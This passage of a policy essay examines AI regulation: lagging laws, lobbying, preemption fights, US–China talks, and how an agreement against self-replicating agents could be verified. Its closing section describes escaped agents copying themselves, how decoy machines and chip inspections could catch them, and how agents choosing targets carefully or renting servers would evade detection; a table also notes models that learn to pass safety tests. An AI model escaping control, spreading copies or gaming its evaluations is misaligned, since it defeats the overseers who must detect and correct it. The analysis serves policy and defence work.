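In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives a more persuasive example from hiring. He writes that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular responsible practice and explain this to the companies they turned down, those companies become more interested in the practice. He says customers sometimes have a similar effect but gives no example.

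Insurers have so far done little to favour one AI system over another. In late 2025, W. R. Berkley and other American insurers sought permission to exclude AI-related claims from company policies. A blanket exclusion makes every system harder to insure, so it gives a buyer no reason to choose a safer one.

### How quickly laws and models arrive

New York legislators introduced the RAISE Act in March 2025, 22 months before it takes effect. CSIS gives some of the later dates for it and for its counterparts:

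| Law | Passed | Signed | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | June 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | By June 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027, audits from 2028 |

While the New York bill waited for the governor's signature, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI released at least eight frontier models, from Grok 4 in July to GPT-5.2 in December. By June 2026, more than six months before the law was due to take effect, Anthropic alone had added Opus 4.6, Mythos and Fable 5. At the late-2025 rate, about 24 more frontier models would appear between the signing of the Illinois law and its first mandatory audits. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the pace of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

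Anthropic (2026) says its laboratory studies of biological risk take so long that more powerful models are available before the results arrive. A regulator that waited for such a study would be judging a model that its developer had already replaced.

Company policies can keep up with new models. Anthropic's version history lists three further revisions between April 2 and May 26, 2026. But a company can loosen its rules just as quickly. Governments can also act fast with powers they already hold, as the export controls of June 2026 showed. Legislators therefore do better to give officials a power they can use quickly than to write a detailed law in response to the latest model.

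### Which rules go out of date

| Rule | What makes it go out of date | How to keep it current |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Very little, except sums of money such as caps and insurance minimums | Raise the sums automatically |
| Compute threshold | Training methods that need less compute | Let officials lower it |
| List of tests | New abilities, and models that have learned to pass | Replace tests regularly |
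| Fixed fine | Growing profits | Tie it to revenue or to the gain from the violation |

Liability rules stay useful as technology changes because courts look at the harm and, under negligence, at the precautions available when it happened. If someone invents a cheap way to contain agents next year, leaving it out may become negligence without any change to the statute. However, firms learn exactly what the law requires only after someone has been hurt and has sued. Amodei wants regulation in addition to liability, and does not want compliance to protect a company from being sued. That seems right, because liability can then cover dangers the regulator has not yet thought of.

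Anthropic's policy shows how hard it is to write a lasting rule. Earlier versions listed the controls that each level of danger required. The third version recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that they have contained the risk, because Anthropic found fixed lists too rigid. This standard will not go out of date, but Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that companies may disagree widely about what counts as good risk assessment. A company in a close race will tend to interpret the standard in its own favor, so someone outside the company needs to judge whether its argument is strong enough.

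A law can impose a *waiting period* without listing the dangers it guards against. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days before a firm may use a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one. Someone still has to define "significantly more powerful", but that is easier than predicting everything the model might do. If a firm normally produces a generation of models every six months, a 90-day wait reduces the number in two years from 4 to about 2.7. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait on its own, which would reduce the number to about 3.7. The difference suggests how much less delay a firm will accept alone than under a law that binds everyone.

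Making every firm wait the same amount of time slows all lineages without helping the safer ones. Amodei prefers requiring firms to hold back training and deployment until they have matching safeguards. A firm with good safeguards could then move ahead sooner, so this rule would also affect which lineages spread.

### Lobbying over the rules

Firms can also change the rules that decide which of their models spread. A likely example is the California and New York bills, which lost their requirements for outside evaluation amid industry opposition. Biologists call a similar process *niche construction*, as when beavers build a dam and live in the pond it creates.

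Lobbying can be a very good investment. Suppose an expected fine of $60 million is just enough to keep both firms in the payoff table careful, and $5 million of lobbying has an even chance of halving it. For a firm that would cut corners, the lobbying saves $15 million on average, three times what it costs. If it succeeds, the expected fine falls to $30 million, and cutting corners becomes the better choice again for both firms.

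A generally weaker rule helps every firm, so each has some reason to let others pay for the lobbying. A firm seeking an exemption that fits only itself has no such reason. Legislators should therefore look especially closely at requests to adjust a revenue threshold, a definition or a starting date, which can be tailored to one firm.

The MisAnthropic signatories accuse Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation". Some of what Amodei asks for would cost rivals more than Anthropic, which already gives outside evaluators employee-like access. But self-interest is poor evidence that a proposal is bad, because a careful firm in the payoff table would also want a law that made its rival's corner-cutting unprofitable, and that law would benefit both firms.

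A better test is whether a firm supports rules that could hurt it. Amodei opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further in most areas, and wants AI companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care. Both positions expose Anthropic to costs it could try to avoid. Williams and Freund, writing in the spring, thought Anthropic still campaigned less for stronger regulation than its own reasoning required.

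Legislators can also make lobbying harder by choosing what happens if they do nothing. For instance, a compute threshold could fall by two thirds each year unless they voted to keep it where it was. Companies that wanted a looser rule would then have to win a public vote every year, whereas under a fixed threshold they only have to block attempts to lower it.

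## Whether rules hold when governments compete

A national law can stop firms at home from undercutting each other, but it does not bind their rivals abroad. If a country's rules are strict, firms may leave and foreign models may replace its own. Its government may also abandon the rules for fear of falling behind.

### How a strict country can lose

A firm that moves its headquarters abroad must still follow each market's rules on what it sells there. The European Union's AI Act covers any company that puts an AI system on the European market, and China's registration rules cover any service offered to the public in mainland China. A firm that moves its laboratories and data centres can escape rules on training and internal use, because those usually apply where the work happens. But moving them is expensive, since one data centre can cost $35 billion. Firms also move to get better access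 to chips and investors. When the Chinese start-up behind the AI agent Manus moved to Singapore in 2025, many observers thought it wanted better access to American capital and technology.

Companies can withhold a product from a market more easily than they can relocate. In 2024 Meta refused to license its new image-reading Llama models to companies and individuals in the European Union, blaming unpredictable regulation, while the models continued to spread elsewhere.

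People can download open weights across borders, so a model that one country refuses to license may soon have a foreign equivalent that anyone can run.

Fear of a rival can weaken rules even if no firm leaves. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in September 2026 that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators think Washington wanted talks because it feared losing its lead, and they expect further American controls to make Chinese firms more self-sufficient. A government that fears losing to a rival in this way will see any delay to its own firms as a danger in itself.

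### What a six-month review does to the lead

Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best open-weight model, which was Chinese, trailed the best public closed models by about three months on December 3, 2026. The best American open-weight model trailed them by about six months. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb found that the gap on the index Raschka used had been almost ten months in December 2024. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months from January 2026 on its own general index.

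The gap between open-weight and frontier models is wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate of six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Suppose the United States delayed every new closed model by six months, while foreign open models came out as before. The table compares this with a 60-day review. A negative number means that the open model would arrive first.

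| Estimate | Lead now (months) | After a six-month review | After a 60-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, general ability | 3 | −3 | 1 |
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| AISI, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 | −2 to 1 | 2 to 5 |
| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 | 0 to 1 | 4 to 5 |

The true lead may be longer than these estimates. An earlier LessWrong analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private tests, which are harder for developers to train for. If the lead is eight to ten months, closed models would still be two to four months ahead after a six-month review.

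The table also assumes that the developer can use the model internally during the review, so work on the next model continues. If the review prevented that work, the loss would grow with every generation. A firm that normally needs six months per generation would need twelve, so it would advance at half speed. It would lose a three-month lead after six months and a 6.5-month lead after thirteen.

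On the other hand, open developers learn from closed models, partly by distilling their outputs. If each month's delay to closed models also delayed open ones by half a month, a six-month review would shorten the lead by only three months. Nobody has measured this effect well enough to say how much of the lead would remain.

The effect of a licence also depends on which models it covers. If it covered every model deployed in the United States, American businesses would have to wait for foreign models as well, and closed models would keep their lead among lawful users. Criminals and foreign users would still get the open models first.

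### The case that national rules are futile

If a country refuses to license a dangerous closed model, an open model with the same abilities will appear within months, so the refusal only delays the danger. The open model may also be more dangerous. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A strict licence could therefore shift copying from lineages with safeguards to those without them.

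Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* applies this argument to hacking. It agrees with the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that governments can no longer keep AI's offensive capabilities from malicious users. Epoch AI provides good evidence for this. It found that the open model GLM 5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser.

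The argument is strongest for harms that need only a few copies. One criminal with one copy may be enough to attack a hospital, and no US licensing rule can delete that copy. The delay still has some value, because defenders can use a closed model to find and repair flaws before attackers can exploit them with an open one. A three-month head start helps protect software that updates automatically, but not a hospital machine that nobody updates.

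### The case that they still work

Harms that need many copies are different, because most large-scale copying needs data centres and customers. If American cloud companies were allowed to host only approved models, an unapproved model could still run on private machines, but it couldn't use most of the world's data-centre capacity, which is in the United States. Controls on chip exports give the United States some influence over the remaining capacity, despite smuggling.

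*Market access* also gives governments power over firms. A firm that must spend $100 million a year to comply with a country's rules will do so if it earns $2 billion a year in profit there, but will leave if it earns $50 million. Italy is a fairly small market, but when its privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI restored the service within about a month by adding an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

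The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the worldwide spread of European rules the "Brussels effect". Firms often follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere when separate versions would be expensive to make. The effect should be stronger for rules on training than for rules on deployment, because a developer won't want to train a second frontier model for Europe but can easily switch on an extra filter for European users.

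The AI LEAD Act shows how a country with a large market can bind foreign suppliers. The Senate Judiciary Committee explains that a foreign developer would have to name an American agent to receive legal papers before offering an AI system in the United States. A developer without one could not deploy any AI system there, and the Attorney General could ask a court to enforce the ban.

Naming an agent costs little, but the agent does not have to pay damages, and a developer with no American assets could ignore a judgment. The bill's rule that victims may then collect from the deployer is much stronger, because a bank that wanted to build on a Chinese model would probably demand a guarantee or choose another model. Neither rule would deter an anonymous developer who published weights on a foreign site and wanted no American customers.

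The best open models also come from a small number of mostly Chinese companies, which the Chinese government can regulate. If it stopped them from publishing new weights, the gap in Raschka's estimate would roughly double, from three months to six, because the best American open model lags by six months. Two governments acting together could therefore slow the spread of open models much more than either could alone.

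Competing governments have a common reason to follow rules that limit self-replicating agents. A commentary from Fudan University suggests that rival countries may share an interest in preventing AI risks. An uncontrolled agent could attack machines in the country that released it, so a country gives up little by not releasing one, even if its rival does.

But governments sometimes release self-spreading software. The United States and Britain blamed Russia's military for NotPetya, a 2017 computer worm aimed at Ukraine. It caused an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide and hit Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft. A shared interest in avoiding accidents may not restrain a government that wants a weapon and thinks it can confine the damage to its target.

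### Washington against the states

American governments also compete with one another. Supporters of a federal override of state AI laws say that a patchwork of rules would burden companies and slow the country in its race with China. Opponents want states to be able to act when Congress does not. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

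| Proposal | Effect on state law |
|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Overrides laws specifically regulating AI development, for three years |
| Senate negotiators' draft, September 2026 | Overrides state AI laws, with no published text to show which |
| AI LEAD Act | Overrides only conflicting laws and lets states give stronger protection |

The Great American AI Act was an early version of the Obernolte–Trahan plan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that it would leave in place state laws on the use and deployment of models. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the resulting standards. Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that this would turn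 the present floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

The line between development and use would be hard to draw for rules on copying. A state law requiring developers to test models for self-replication would probably count as regulating development, while one capping the number of agents a company runs would probably count as regulating use. A requirement to build such a cap into an agent before selling it could count as either, and companies would have good reason to sue over it.

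The patchwork argument depends on how different the state laws are. Suppose each law costs a developer $2 million a year to follow. Three laws would cost $6 million, or 1.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, the level at which California's strictest duties begin. Fifty incompatible laws would cost $100 million, or 20%. The present burden seems modest because the three main state laws are similar, but Congress could reasonably want to prevent fifty incompatible ones. It could do so by standardising forms and definitions while still letting states demand more safety.

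Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Bills not enacted before the present Congress ends will lapse, so sponsors will have to reintroduce the AI LEAD Act and the licensing bills. Senator Durbin, a sponsor of the AI LEAD Act, is retiring. Republican Ted Cruz, who according to Stan was one of the three senators who led the September talks, will no longer chair the Senate Commerce Committee.

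*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, 2026) considered strong federal AI legislation much more likely after the election. Trump can still veto it, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. Complete preemption of state law without strong federal rules now looks unlikely. A bargain is more plausible, because Trahan, a Democrat, has already proposed temporary preemption, and industry might accept tougher federal tests in return. This would help control copying only if the federal rules were in force before the state rules lapsed.

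### What the United States and China have agreed

China and the United States agreed in May 2026 to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At the White House in September, President Xi urged safeguards while President Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

The September summit did produce written commitments. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which announce a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for discussing AI incidents. The texts differ even on what to call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's statement that both sides had agreed on "super intelligence", but the Chinese text uses "AI".

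Neither passage mentions replication or autonomous agents, and neither does the fuller Chinese list of results in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Still, analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) said the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

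The channel may be meant for incidents such as an escaped agent, but the governments have not said so. A week before the November summit, Bessent said they would also share methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two days before the leaders met, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that public statements still had not explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

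Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI in Shenzhen on November 19, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump nevertheless warned that regulation could hamper innovation.

The next day Bessent described a more specific understanding about military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first statement would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not.

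According to Voice of America (2026), no written statement released after the talks contained this understanding. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how it will work. Bessent's remarks are about who decides on an attack, so they would not stop anyone from releasing a civilian agent that copies itself.

### What an agreement on replication would have to verify

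A useful agreement might commit both countries to banning the release of agents that can start more agents without enforceable limits. To check compliance directly, each government would need to know where the other's chips are, what models those chips train and which copies they run.

*Chips* are the easiest to verify because few factories make them and large groups of them use a lot of electricity. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts with cooling, so a site with 700,000 of them needs about a gigawatt, which is hard to hide from satellites. Inspectors could compare the chips at declared sites with sales records, but those records would not include smuggled chips or chips from undeclared factories.

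Training runs are harder to verify, because the same chips can train a model or serve customers. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the weights they are using, so that inspectors can later compare these fingerprints with the developer's account of its training. Checking a random sample of chips can be enough to find a large run.

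Running *copies* are by far the hardest. The table below assumes that a country has declared a million chips and that inspectors always recognise a forbidden activity when they check a chip involved in it.

| Hidden activity | Chips used | Power needed | Chips to check for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training run | 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 300 |
| Small group of copies | 100 | 140 kilowatts | 29,500 |
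| One copy | 1 | 1.4 kilowatts | 950,000 |

Even these figures overstate how well inspectors would do. A small model can run outside the declared data centres, and an authorised copy may have the same weights as an unauthorised one. To tell them apart, inspectors would need a register of permits, which might reveal each country's commercial and military secrets.

Spreading agents are in one way easier to find, because they have to contact other machines. Security researchers already run decoy computers to catch worms. If they had 10,000 decoys among the roughly 4.3 billion addresses in IPv4, the older internet address system, an agent trying addresses at random would have a 95% chance of hitting a decoy within about 1.3 million attempts. A thousand copies, each making a thousand attempts an hour, would reach that total in under 80 minutes. This method doesn't require access to the other country's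 data centres, but it would miss an agent that chose its targets carefully or rented servers. It also wouldn't show who had released the agent.

An agreement that promised no unauthorised copies would therefore be almost impossible to verify. The two governments could more realistically check each other's precautions. Each could require developers to test models for self-replication before publishing weights, require cloud companies to remove unauthorised agents, and let the other side observe some of the tests. They could also hold joint drills with a harmless agent to see how quickly cloud companies find and stop it.

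The incident channel would need a deadline. If an escaped agent doubled every three days, there would be twice as many copies by New York's 72-hour reporting deadline and 32 times as many by California's usual 15-day deadline. Either deadline would also have to start when the agent escaped or soon after, so developers would need to notice the escape themselves.
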